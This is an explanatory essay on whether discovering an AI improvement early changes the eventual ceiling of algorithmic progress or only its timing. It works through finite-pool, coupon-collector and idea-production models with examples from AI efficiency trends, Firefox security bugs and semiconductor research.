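# Fixed-pool fishing-out: whether an early AI advance changes where progress ends or when it gets there

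## Where AI progress ends and when it gets there

Fixed-pool fishing-out is the argument that finding an advance in artificial intelligence early makes little lasting difference to progress. It assumes that there are only a limited number of ways to improve AI systems. If a research group finds one early, nobody else will find it later, so the field ends up with the same methods it would have had anyway. On this view, progress stops at the same level and gets there at about the same date. The name compares these methods to fish in a lake that nobody restocks, where each fish caught now leaves one fewer to catch later. "Fishing out" alone has a wider sense, the fall in discoveries per unit of research effort as the easier ones are made, whether or not discoveries would ever run out.

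People ask this question mostly because safety research, which aims to keep AI systems reliable and under human control, sometimes also makes them more capable. A 2026 LessWrong forum post, *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, gives the standard example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which researchers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. The researchers wanted models to behave better, but the method also made them more capable. Some people defend such work by arguing that others would soon have made the same advance. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI company Conjecture, lists this defence as a dangerous argument.

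### Computation, software and algorithmic efficiency

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three inputs to progress in the most advanced AI: computation, algorithms and data. More computation lets a developer train a larger model on more data, and the amount used to train the most computation-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Better algorithms and better data, which people in the field loosely call software, get more out of each unit of computation. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, probably took less computation to train than the earlier GPT-4.5, but it does better on a range of tests.

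Here, an *improvement* is a single idea that makes AI systems better, or cheaper to train or run. It may be a new architecture (the layout of the calculations inside a model), an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model during training), a method of choosing data or a faster piece of code. Examples in a 2026 issue of the research group Epoch AI's newsletter include the switch from LSTMs, an older design that works through a text one piece at a time, to the transformer, the design behind most current language models. They also include more modest changes, such as filtering the training data.

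Researchers measure progress in AI software by *algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given level of AI performance. If the computation halves, efficiency doubles. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by this measure algorithmic efficiency rose 700-fold.

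Cost is a rougher guide because it reflects newer chips as well as newer software. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who estimated that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and could beat its score for about $73 in early 2026. That fall of about 600-fold is smaller than the fall due to algorithms alone, although cheaper chips should have made it larger. This may be partly because the two comparisons use different tests of what it takes to match GPT-2.

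Estimates of the yearly pace also vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report* cites algorithmic efficiency rising twofold to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of about sixfold, and the Epoch AI piece gives a guess of tenfold, with an 80% range from two to fifty. Even at the lower figures, a field whose software is a year ahead can do the same work with a half or a third of the computation.

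A single efficiency figure is also incomplete, because some improvements help large models more than small ones. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than an LSTM at a small scale, and 26 times less at a scale thirty times larger. The example that follows leaves out this effect of scale.

### A field with five improvements left

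Suppose a small field trains one kind of model to turn speech into text, and exactly five improvements remain: a cleaner set of recordings, a better optimiser, a new architecture, arithmetic with fewer digits and faster code for the chips. Each halves the computation needed to reach a given accuracy, whichever of the others are already in use.

These five make up the field's *pool*, the set of improvements that researchers could find but have not yet found. It is a *finite pool* because it holds a fixed number of improvements and research adds nothing to it. If nothing unusual happens, the researchers find one improvement a year in the order given above. Efficiency doubles five times, reaching 32 times its starting value at the end of year 5. That is the *ceiling*, the level of performance the field reaches once every available improvement is in use. The *plateau* is the time the field then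 spends at or very near the ceiling.

A ceiling in this sense limits only what software can contribute. The speech models would keep improving after year 5 with more computation, so any comparison has to hold computation fixed.

Low ceilings of this sort are easy to find in practice. Cunningham and colleagues mention the kernel, the code that carries out a basic calculation on a chip. A kernel that runs at 50% efficiency today can become at most twice as efficient. The ceiling for AI as a whole is much harder to locate, and it depends on what one counts as available. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) separates the limits of intelligence itself from the limits of one approach to building it, since even the best possible neural network might fall far short of what the same computation could achieve by other means. Likewise, the speech field's factor of 32 is the limit for those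 five improvements, and someone who knew of a sixth would set the limit higher.

If one group finds the new architecture in year 2, a year before the field would otherwise have found it, this is an *early find*. The *level gain* is how much further along the field is at a given date because of the find. At the end of year 2, efficiency is 8 times its starting value instead of 4 times. The *time saved* is how much sooner the field reaches a given level. Here, the field reaches 8 times its starting efficiency a year sooner. On a graph of efficiency against time, the level gain is the vertical gap between the curves with and without the early find, and the time saved is the horizontal gap.

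In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar distinction for the curve of human civilisation's value over time. An "advancement" shifts this curve earlier, and a "gain" raises it by a fixed amount at every date.

How the early find affects the speech field after year 2 depends on what happens to the improvements still in the pool. The table shows algorithmic efficiency at the end of each year as a multiple of its starting value.

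| Year | No early find | Architecture a year early, other finds on their old dates | Architecture a year early, later finds a year early too | Faster code a year early, other finds on their old dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 6 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

If the shorter arithmetic depends on a chip that comes out in year 4, and the faster code depends on the arithmetic, the later finds keep their old dates. The researchers then get little out of year 3, and the lead is gone by the end of that year. If the later finds don't have to wait for anything else, the same people can turn to the arithmetic in year 3 and the code in year 4, since the architecture is already settled, and the whole remaining schedule moves up by a year.

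### The same ceiling and the same date

The fishing-out argument makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The *same-ceiling thesis* is that an early advance doesn't change the height of the ceiling, and the *same-date thesis* is that it doesn't change when the plateau begins.

In the speech field, the same-ceiling thesis is true in every column of the table, because five halvings make a factor of 32 in any order. The same-date thesis is true only where the architecture comes early and everything else keeps its original date. If the later finds also come earlier, the plateau begins at the end of year 4 instead of year 5.

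The plateau also begins a year sooner if the early find is the faster code, even though work on everything else goes no faster. The field reaches its ceiling only when the last improvement arrives, and the code would have been last. So an early find can bring the plateau forward either by speeding up other research or by being the improvement that would have come last.

In year 6, the field's efficiency is 32 whatever happened earlier, so the level gain from the early find is zero. A measurement taken that year would not show that the field had its best models for a year longer in two of the four histories. That extra year matters a great deal if the worry is about time. The LessWrong post argues that faster AI progress leaves less time for slow work, such as campaigning for a pause in development or building technology to verify how much computation developers are using.

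People can make the same mistake when they say "it would have happened anyway." Ord discusses breakthroughs that were bound to come sooner or later, and thinks farming was probably one, since people took it up independently in at least five parts of the world. Ord concludes that whoever makes such a breakthrough now brings it forward. This is a smaller effect than creating something that would never have existed, but it still changes the date. The inevitability of an improvement supports the same-ceiling thesis, but it gives little support to the same-date thesis unless there is also some reason to think that the rest of the schedule will not move.

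In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord imagines a short burst that puts every kind of progress a year ahead, and expects the lead to last afterwards. If only some areas moved ahead, Ord would expect the areas left behind to hold them back. An early find in AI is nearly always partial in this way, because one idea arrives while the chips, the data and the other ideas stay where they were. How much of the lead lasts then depends on how closely the rest of the research relies on that idea.

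The same-date thesis is also a matter of degree, which the table doesn't show because it uses whole years. The thesis is true for practical purposes if an early find brings the plateau forward by an afternoon, but a year matters in a field whose efficiency grows several-fold in that time.

### Three pictures of the pool

Everything so far has assumed a finite pool, and there is a reasonable case for one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) holds that gains from AI software must level off eventually, though it puts the upper bound very far above present levels. If the pool is finite, the same-ceiling thesis follows with little further argument, provided that finding one improvement early does not put another out of reach. The remaining question is whether an early advance changes when progress reaches that ceiling.

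The pool might instead be unlimited, with each improvement taking more work to find than the one before. Such a field has no ceiling and never plateaus, so neither thesis applies as it stands. An early find could still leave the field permanently ahead, or the lead could shrink as researchers reach the harder problems sooner.

Or the pool might grow as researchers make discoveries. Suppose the new speech architecture allows two refinements that nobody could have looked for without it. Finding the architecture a year early would let researchers start looking for those refinements, and then for whatever they make possible, a year early too. The LessWrong post gives a real example. Researchers noticed that language models answered better when the prompt included "let's think step by step", which looked like a small trick for getting more out of existing models. According to the post, that trick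 led to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

Actual AI research need not fit any one of these throughout. In models like the one Cunningham and colleagues use, past progress can make the next improvement either harder or easier to find, and which it does has to be measured. Some kinds of work seem to be a mixture. For example, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes tuning software for a particular combination of chips and model size. The gains from each round of tuning have a ceiling, but the combination keeps changing, and each change leads to a new round with its own ceiling.

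## One early find from a finite pool

In the speech field, one improvement was due each year. A more realistic model makes the dates random, because nobody knows in advance when each idea will be found. Basic probability theory then gives the size of both the level gain and the time saved. The example uses round numbers for easy arithmetic, since nobody has counted the improvements still open to AI research or measured how quickly researchers find a particular one.

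### A pool of a hundred improvements

Suppose the pool holds N equally valuable improvements. Researchers have the same chance per year of finding each remaining improvement, regardless of which others they have found. This chance is the *find rate*, h. Let N be 100 and h be 0.1 a year. Because the rate applies continuously, the chance of finding a particular improvement within a full year is about 9.5% rather than 10%.

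The wait for any one improvement then follows an exponential distribution, so the chance that it lasts longer than t years is e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718, as Sheffield explains in *Exponential random variables*, a lecture for a probability course at MIT. After 10 years this chance is e^(−1), or about 0.37, so on average 37 improvements are still in the pool and researchers have found the other 63. By year t, researchers will have found an average of N(1 − e^(−ht)) improvements.

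Software engineers have used the same model for decades to predict how many bugs testers will find in a program. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (Pai, 2013) describes a version that Jelinski and Moranda developed in 1972. In this version, a program starts with a fixed number of faults, each equally likely to cause a failure. Failures are independent, and programmers fix each fault immediately without introducing a new one. These are the assumptions of the finite pool, with improvements in place of faults, and the formula is the same.

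In nearly all the basic models that Pai covers, the pace of discovery is proportional to the number of faults left. The same rule applies to the pool here. Researchers find ten improvements a year when 100 are left, five a year when 50 are left, and one a year when ten are left. In this simplest form of fishing out, discoveries become rarer even though researchers work as hard as ever and no single improvement has become harder to find.

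Now suppose one group finds an improvement at the very start. By year t, the field will have that improvement and, on average, 99(1 − e^(−ht)) of the others. The final total is still 100. Without the early find, the field would have had that improvement by then with probability 1 − e^(−ht), so the level gain at year t is e^(−ht), the chance that nobody would yet have found it.

| Year | Average finds, no early find | Average finds, one early find | Level gain |
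|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 9.52 | 10.42 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 39.35 | 39.95 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 63.21 | 63.58 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 86.47 | 86.60 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 95.02 | 95.07 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 99.33 | 99.33 | 0.01 |

The lead of 0.37 of an improvement is an average. If the same ten years could be run many times, the field would be one improvement ahead in 37 runs out of 100. In the other 63, someone else would have found the improvement by then, so the lead would be gone. If each improvement raises algorithmic efficiency by 5%, the ceiling is about 130 times the starting level, and the average lead in year 10 is just under 2%.

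These figures are small because the pool is large, but the effect on the one improvement found early is considerable. Without the early find, the field would have waited an average of 1/h, or ten years, for that idea. The field therefore gets an average of ten extra years of use from the idea, nearly all before the plateau.

### When the search ends

The same-ceiling thesis is true in this model because the field ends up with 100 improvements either way. To test the same-date thesis, we need to know when researchers find the last improvement.

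This is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which *Maximum of Exponential Random Variables, Hurwitz's Zeta Function, and the Partition Function* (Barak-Pelleg, Berend and Kolesnik, 2020) traces back at least as far as the mathematician de Moivre. A company puts one coupon in each packet of its product, and a customer wants at least one of each of n equally common types. The first packet always contains a new type. Once the customer has j types, a fraction (n − j)/n of packets contain a missing type, so finding the next one takes n/(n − j) packets on average. These waits add up to an average of nH_n packets for the full set, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n.

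For 100 types, H_n is 5.19 and the customer needs about 519 packets. More than 400 of them contain only duplicates.

In the research model, the packets correspond to results, which arrive at a rate of ten a year. Each result is equally likely to be any of the 100 improvements, so some repeat what the field already knows. At that rate, 519 results take 51.9 years, which is H_N/h. The last ten improvements take about 29 of those years, more than half, and the last one alone takes ten years on average.

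With one improvement found at the start, 99 are left and the average finishing time is H_99/h, or 51.8 years. The early find shortens the average by exactly 1/(Nh), or 1.2 months, because the field skips the wait for the first find from a full pool.

The time saved stays the same as the level gain shrinks. By year 30 the level gain is down to 0.05 of an improvement, but the field is then finding only half an improvement a year, so this lead still takes 1.2 months to make up. On a graph, the curves with and without the early find get closer vertically as they flatten, but the horizontal gap between them doesn't change.

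The average of 1.2 months is a poor guide to any single history. *A random walk among random graphs* (2024) proves that, in continuous time, the collector finishes at the longest of n independent exponential waits. Removing one wait changes the finishing time only if it was the longest. Each of the 100 improvements is equally likely to be the last that researchers find, so in 99 histories out of 100 the early find doesn't move the finishing date. In the other one, the plateau begins when researchers find what would have been the second-last improvement. A one in a hundred chance of finishing, on average, ten years sooner gives the average of 1.2 months.

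Even the ten-year gap between the last two finds varies a lot, with about a 10% chance of being less than a year and a 14% chance of being more than twenty. This is partly why the finishing date is hard to predict. It falls between year 38 and year 69 in four histories out of five, so nobody who saw only one history could detect a shift of 1.2 months.

The size of the pool affects the time saved much more than the length of the search. H_N grows slowly, roughly as the natural logarithm of N plus 0.577. With 1,000 improvements instead of 100, the search takes about 75 years instead of 52, but an early find saves less than four days on average. With only five improvements, as in the speech field, and the same find rate, the search takes 23 years and an early find saves two years on average, because it has a one in five chance of saving ten years. The same-date thesis is therefore a much better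 approximation for a large pool of small improvements than for a handful of big ones.

### Working through a known list

Blind search is slow because so much of the work leads back to ideas the field already has. If researchers knew exactly which improvements were left, they could work through them one by one. At ten a year, the pace at which the blind search begins, they would finish all 100 in 10 years instead of 52. If they started with one already in hand, they would finish in 9.9 years.

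That again saves 1.2 months, but now the saving is certain and doesn't depend on which improvement came early. In a queue, the early find frees researchers to move straight on to the next item, so every later find comes 1.2 months sooner. In a blind search, nobody knows where to direct the freed effort, so the other finds keep their dates. The level gain is also different in a queue, where the field stays one whole improvement ahead almost until the end and then loses that lead as it reaches the ceiling.

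Researchers can work through a queue only if they know what is left, which is much harder than knowing what others have already found. Reading the literature prevents some duplicated work but may give few clues about where the next idea is. Tuning code for a new chip is probably close to working through a queue, because engineers can measure which calculations still run slowly. Looking for a better architecture is probably closer to a blind search.

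Both versions also rely on researchers sharing what they find. *The slowest coupon collector's problem* (2022) deals with several collectors who each need their own full set. If two AI companies keep everything secret and each searches the pool of 100 at the same find rate, the slower one finishes after about 59 years on average. An early find that one company keeps secret brings that date forward by an average of 18 days. The other company still has to find the same improvement itself.

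### Easy and hard improvements

Real improvements differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose 90 of the 100 are easy, each with a find rate of 1 a year, and 10 are hard, each with a find rate of 0.05 a year. Researchers then wait an average of one year for a particular easy improvement and 20 years for a particular hard one.

The coupon problem has a version for coupons that are not equally common. Pandey (2020), in *The mean and variance in coupons required to complete a collection*, works through a solution from a textbook by Ross. The collection is complete by time t only if every separate wait is over by then, and because the waits are independent, the chance of this is the product of the separate chances. For two improvements with find rates a and b, the average finishing time works out as

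1/a + 1/b − 1/(a + b).

The first two terms are the average waits for each improvement, and the subtracted term is the average wait for whichever comes first. With one easy and one hard improvement, the average wait for both is 20.05 years. Finding the easy one early reduces this to 20 years, a saving of about 17 days. Finding the hard one early reduces it to one year, because only the easy one is left.

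With the full pool the contrast is even sharper. Researchers take about five years on average to find all 90 easy improvements, but 58.6 years to find all ten hard ones. An early easy find would change the finishing date only if that improvement would otherwise have been found last, after all the hard ones, which is so unlikely that the average saving is about one second. An early hard find saves two years on average. It makes no difference in nine histories out of ten, and in the tenth it brings the finishing date forward by an average of twenty years.

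The level gain from an easy improvement fades faster, from 0.37 after one year to less than 0.01 after five. The gain from a hard one is still 0.78 after five years and 0.61 after ten.

If other researchers would soon have found an improvement anyway, it is an easy one, and finding it early has almost no effect on when a field like this reaches its ceiling. An improvement they would have found only eventually may be one of the hard ones that delay the end of the search, so finding it early could matter much more.

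A group that searches the same way as everyone else is very likely to find an easy improvement. The easy ones have a combined find rate of 90 a year and the hard ones only 0.5, so the next find has a 99.4% chance of being easy. A group with an unusual approach may be better placed to find a hard improvement. If so, it would probably affect the finishing date more than its number of discoveries suggests.

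Security bugs in web browsers show how uneven find rates can be. Mozilla, the company behind Firefox, has long used fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that fuzzing works well but reaches some parts of the code much more easily than others. Expert researchers can find bugs that fuzzing misses by reasoning through the source code, but they are scarce and the work is slow. Some bugs therefore survive for a long time. Willison mentions two that Mozilla has described, one 15 years old and the other 20.

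### Growing research effort

This section has so far assumed that the amount of research stays the same from year to year, but in AI it is growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calculations that research effort triples every year. They base this on estimates that staff at leading AI companies grows two- to threefold a year and the number of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold. Effort may now be growing even faster. They quote OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

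Growing effort is simple to handle if one measures time in work done instead of years. The software engineer Musa did this for bug-hunting with a model that counts the computer time testers use. According to Pai, it was the first model to allow for changes in testing effort. On this measure, the pool empties exactly as before, and an early find always saves the same amount of work.

In the pool of 100, the early find saves as much work as the field does in 1.2 months at its starting pace. If effort triples every year and the find rate rises in proportion, the field works nine times as fast after two years and can do that much work in about four days. By then, the early find saves only about four days on the expected path. The level gain also fades faster, to 0.48 of an improvement after two years, compared with 0.82 if effort had stayed the same.

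At this pace the field finds everything in about 3.7 years instead of 52. By then it works nearly 60 times as fast as at the start, and the average time saved falls to about 15 hours. In the rare case where the early find would otherwise have come last, the saving shrinks from ten years to about two months.

The find rate may grow more slowly than effort, because people working on the same problems at the same time often duplicate each other's results. If effort tripled each year but the find rate rose only 1.7-fold, an early find would still save about 12 days after two years. The time saved falls either way, as long as the find rate keeps rising.

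Firefox shows how quickly this can happen. According to monthly figures quoted by Willison, Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs a month throughout 2025, then 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April, which was more than in all of 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to more capable AI models and better ways of directing them and filtering their results. At the 2025 pace, a person who found one of the April bugs in January 2026 might have been years ahead of anyone else, but the lead turned out to be three months.

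It is less clear that the bugs form a finite pool. Mozilla argues in *The zero-days are numbered* that "the defects are finite", but warns in the same post that as AI does more of the programming, code could become too complicated for people to understand. Bugs could then grow more complex as fast as AI gets better at finding them, or faster. The search was not over by the autumn. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) note in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that many recent releases have included more security fixes, and a newer OpenAI model had found another 81 bugs by November, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some of these may be hard bugs that earlier searches missed, and others may have arrived with new code.

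Researchers often can't tell a finite pool from an endless one by looking at the record of finds. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people find security holes in a given program at a constant rate over long periods. An endless supply could produce a constant rate, but a large finite pool would produce a nearly constant one at first. If there were 10,000 improvements, each found at a rate of 0.001 a year, researchers would find about ten in the first year and about ten in the tenth. The Firefox figures for 2025 also show no clear trend, and nothing in them pointed to what happened the following April.

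### Improvements that need more computing power

Some ideas are useless when researchers first have them. An architecture might work only in models so large that nobody can afford to train them yet. Suppose one of the 100 improvements is like this, and enough computing power becomes available in year 10. A group that finds it at the start gains nothing from it for ten years. There is a 63% chance that somebody else would have found it by year 10 anyway, in which case the early find saves no time. In the other 37% of cases, the field gets to use the improvement sooner, unless researchers would have found it quickly once the computing power was there.

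Computing power can also determine the date of the plateau. Suppose the chips this improvement needs will not exist until year 80. In 97% of histories, with or without the early find, researchers will have found all 100 improvements by then, so the field reaches its ceiling when the chips arrive. The same-date thesis then holds for a much simpler reason than in blind search. It holds even if the early find speeds up the rest of the research, because finding the other improvements sooner does not make the chips arrive sooner.

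This is a realistic possibility, since Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress in AI has historically gone along with growth in computing power. But an early find could also bring the necessary computing power sooner, if it makes AI products more profitable. They describe a feedback loop in which more capable AI produces more income, some of which pays for more chips.

### The premises of each thesis

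Neither thesis requires that effort be steady or that all improvements be equally valuable or equally hard to find. These assumptions affect only the size of the level gain and the time the early find saves. The table lists the premises the theses do require.

| Premise | Same-ceiling thesis | Same-date thesis |
|---|---|---|
| The pool has a fixed number of improvements, and research adds none | Needed | Needed |
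| An early find does not put another improvement out of reach or reduce its value | Needed | Needed |
| Researchers keep searching until they have found everything | Needed | Needed |
| Computing power is the same with and without the early find | Needed | Needed |
| The early find does not make other improvements easier to find | Not needed | Needed in addition |
| The effort that the early find frees does not bring other finds forward | Not needed | Needed in addition |
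| The early find would not have been the last improvement to arrive | Not needed | Needed in addition |

The lead from an early find is certain to disappear only if researchers keep searching. If funding for the pool of 100 ran out in year 30, about five improvements would remain unfound on average. There would be a 5% chance that the field would never have made the early find otherwise, and in that case the lead would be permanent.

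The three additional premises for the same-date thesis can fail independently. In a queue, the freed effort brings every later find forward. In a blind search it doesn't, but the early find might otherwise have been the last to arrive. The thesis can hold without any of these premises only if something else determines when the plateau begins, such as the date the necessary chips become available.

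## Ideas that get harder to find without running out

In the pool of 100, improvements become harder to find because fewer remain. Improvements can also become harder to find in a field that will never run out of them, and the lead from an early find can shrink there too, so a shrinking lead is not evidence that progress has a ceiling.

### Jones's equation

Economists often describe this kind of slowdown with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 as part of a theory of economic growth. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives it in a form close to this one, where R is research effort and A is the stock of ideas that researchers have already found:

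new ideas per year = R × A^φ

Jones also gives R an exponent to allow for duplicated work, which the examples here leave out.

The exponent φ (phi) sets how past discoveries affect the next one. If φ is zero, they have no effect, and the same effort produces the same number of ideas every year. If φ is positive, past discoveries make researchers more productive. If φ is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder, which economists call fishing out. Jones assumes that φ is less than 1. Paul Romer's influential 1990 model assumed that φ is exactly 1, in which case constant effort makes the stock of ideas grow by the same percentage every year.

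When φ is negative, ideas get harder to find but never run out, although some summaries of the model mistakenly say that only a finite number exist. The flow of new ideas stays positive because a positive number raised to any power is positive. The flow also shrinks too slowly to put a ceiling on A. With constant effort, A^(1−φ) rises by (1−φ)R every year, so A eventually passes any level. When φ is −1, for example, A² rises by 2R a year, and A grows roughly like the square root of time forever.

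Suppose researchers in a field know 50 ideas and R is 500. With φ at −1, they find 500/A ideas a year, which is ten at first, five once they know 100 ideas, and two and a half once they know 200. The table compares this endless field with the pool of 100 improvements and a find rate of 0.1 a year, where researchers also find about ten in the first year. The last two columns show the level gain if one group makes one extra find at the start.

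| Year | New finds, pool of 100 | New finds, endless field | Level gain, pool of 100 | Level gain, endless field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.3 | 36.6 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 63.2 | 61.8 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 86.5 | 100.0 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 99.3 | 179.1 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 270.2 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

After ten years the totals differ by less than two finds. The pool's total would typically vary by about five through chance alone, so nobody could tell yet which field was going to stop, though the difference is obvious by year 50.

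The early find saves about 1.2 months in the endless field, the same as the average in the pool, although there is no plateau to reach sooner. The level gain is again the time saved multiplied by the current pace of discovery, so it shrinks as the pace falls.

The same rule applies to other values of φ, as long as effort stays constant. When φ is zero, the pace never changes and the field stays one idea ahead permanently. When φ is between zero and 1, the pace rises, so the lead grows in number of ideas but shrinks as a percentage of the stock. The percentage lead lasts only when φ reaches 1.

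Ideas are interchangeable in Jones's equation. An early find adds one to the stock, but the equation does not include whether someone would later have found the same idea or a better one, which would require a model of individual ideas.

### Searching a distribution that never changes

The agricultural economists Robert Evenson and Yoav Kislev built such a model after studying how breeders develop sugarcane. *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (1976) describes a breeding station in Barbados that spent decades testing seedlings from random crosses. The station released ten important varieties between 1902 and 1912, but only one between 1914 and 1928. In 1929 the breeders began a second programme, in which they chose the parent plants for particular traits. They tested about 1,800 seedlings for each of its first five successful varieties and about 2,700 for each of the next nine. The old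 programme, which was still running, needed 13,000 seedlings per success.

Evenson and Kislev treat each test as a random draw from a distribution of possible yields. Farmers switch to the best plant in a trial only if it beats the variety they already grow. Success becomes rarer because the variety to beat keeps getting better, even though the seedlings are as good as ever.

*A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994) extended this idea to a whole economy, and Kortum published a further version in 1997. In the model, researchers draw techniques of random quality for making various goods, and the distribution of undiscovered techniques never changes. A technique earns a patent only if it beats every earlier one for the same good. Kortum wanted to explain why patents by American inventors had stayed roughly level while the number of American researchers had grown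 dramatically.

After K draws, each is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest draw set a record is 1/K. Adding these chances for every draw so far gives the average number of records, H_K, the same sum as in the coupon collector's problem. It is 5.2 after 100 draws and 9.8 after 10,000. Doubling the number of draws adds only about 0.7 of a record, so to keep setting records at a steady pace, researchers must increase their total draws by a constant percentage each year.

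Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves a related theorem. After a large number of draws K, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/K, whatever distribution the draws come from. The exact chance depends on luck in the earlier draws, and K times this chance approaches an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 as K grows. In about one case in ten, the best idea so far is so good that the chance of beating it is less than a tenth of 1/K.

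The theorem also holds when quality has an upper limit, but how good the best idea becomes depends heavily on the distribution. For three distributions, the table gives the quality that only one draw in K would beat. Under the uniform distribution, every quality between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Under the exponential, very good ideas are rare, but quality has no upper limit. The Pareto distribution produces extreme values much more often. In this example, the chance that a Pareto draw exceeds x is 1/x².

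| Draws (K) | Uniform, between 0 and 1 | Exponential, with an average of 1 | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 9.2 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 13.8 | 1,000 |

Only the uniform distribution has a ceiling. Making a hundred times as many draws adds 4.6 to the best idea under the exponential distribution and multiplies it by ten under the Pareto. So if total draws grow by a constant percentage each year, the best idea improves by a constant amount under the exponential and by a constant percentage under the Pareto. Kortum assumed a Pareto distribution because no other distribution turns a steady flow of patents into steady percentage growth. Jones shows that thinner-tailed distributions can also produce such growth if the number of draws explodes, as it may when researchers combine existing ideas.

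But records arrive equally often under all three distributions, so counting breakthroughs without measuring their size cannot show whether the field has a ceiling.

### A lucky early idea

Suppose that AI researchers are searching for better optimisers in this way, and one group gets lucky and finds an optimiser that only one draw in 10,000 would beat. If the field makes 1,000 draws a year, the average wait for something better is ten years. The chance that nobody has beaten the optimiser after t years is e^(−t/10), which falls to 5% after thirty years. The same formula applies to an improvement still unfound in the pool of 100, but unlike the search of that pool, this search never ends.

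If draws triple every year, the field makes its first 10,000 in about 2.3 years instead of ten. The chance that the lucky optimiser is still the best falls to 5% after 3.2 years. Even an optimiser ten times as rare, which only one draw in 100,000 would beat, would stay the best only slightly longer. The field would need 100 years to make 100,000 draws at a constant pace, but needs about 4.3 years with tripling.

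The lucky optimiser stops giving the field a head start once somebody finds a better one. If two histories have the same later draws but only one includes the lucky find, that history is ahead until a draw beats the find. That draw also beats everything found so far in the other history, so from then on researchers in both use the same optimiser. The level gain falls to zero, and all better optimisers arrive on the same dates as they would have without the find. The field has still had several years of use from a better optimiser. In Jones's equation, by contrast, the field keeps its head start of 1.2 months for as long as effort stays constant.

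The gain from an early find can therefore disappear completely even in a field with no ceiling, provided the new idea replaces the old one. A model normally trains with one optimiser at a time, so a better one makes the old one redundant. But a developer can use cleaner data and faster code together, as in the speech field, so finding one doesn't remove the gain from the other. Kortum's model allows for many separate searches, one for each type of good, and the argument then applies within each search.

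It also depends on later draws being independent of earlier finds. If other researchers learned something from the lucky optimiser that helped them find better ones, those would arrive sooner too. Kortum leaves out such effects to keep the model simple, but doesn't claim they are unimportant. He suggests one could add them by letting discoveries shift the distribution.

Evenson and Kislev do let the distribution shift, but through basic research rather than earlier applied finds. In the sugarcane case, breeders had to learn how to make the plants flower and reproduce sexually before they could test large numbers of new crosses. In one version of the model, basic research improves the whole distribution by a fixed amount each year. Better techniques get harder to find as the technology in use catches up with basic knowledge. In the long run, technology improves at exactly the pace of basic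 research, and more applied research only narrows the gap between them.

A lucky find in applied research also narrows the gap, but further improvements then come more slowly until the gap returns to its usual size and the lead is gone. If basic knowledge advances early and basic research then continues at its old pace, both the distribution and the technology people use stay ahead of where they would have been.

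### The rising cost of progress

There is strong evidence that steady progress takes more and more research. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimate the number of semiconductor researchers by dividing research spending at the main semiconductor companies and their equipment suppliers by the wages of highly educated workers. The estimated increase for the industry ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on which spending they include. For the whole American economy, they estimate that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed somewhat,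 so the growth produced by each unit of research has fallen by a factor of 41.

Research on cancer became more productive until the mid-1980s and then less so, and one of their two measures for cotton shows a rise. But research productivity fell in nearly every other case, including corn, soybeans, wheat and most of the companies they examined.

In this work an "idea" is a percentage improvement, so every doubling counts the same. Bloom and colleagues admit that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Jones writes β for 1 − φ, which measures how quickly percentage improvements get harder as the stock grows. For chips, β is about 0.2. Each doubling took about 15% more research than the one before, which compounds to roughly eighteenfold over 21 doublings. But adding a fixed number of transistors became easier, because φ is about 0.8, which is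 positive. For the American economy, β is about 3 and φ about −2, so even improvements of a fixed size became harder. After each doubling of productivity, the country needs eight times as much research to keep growing at the same rate.

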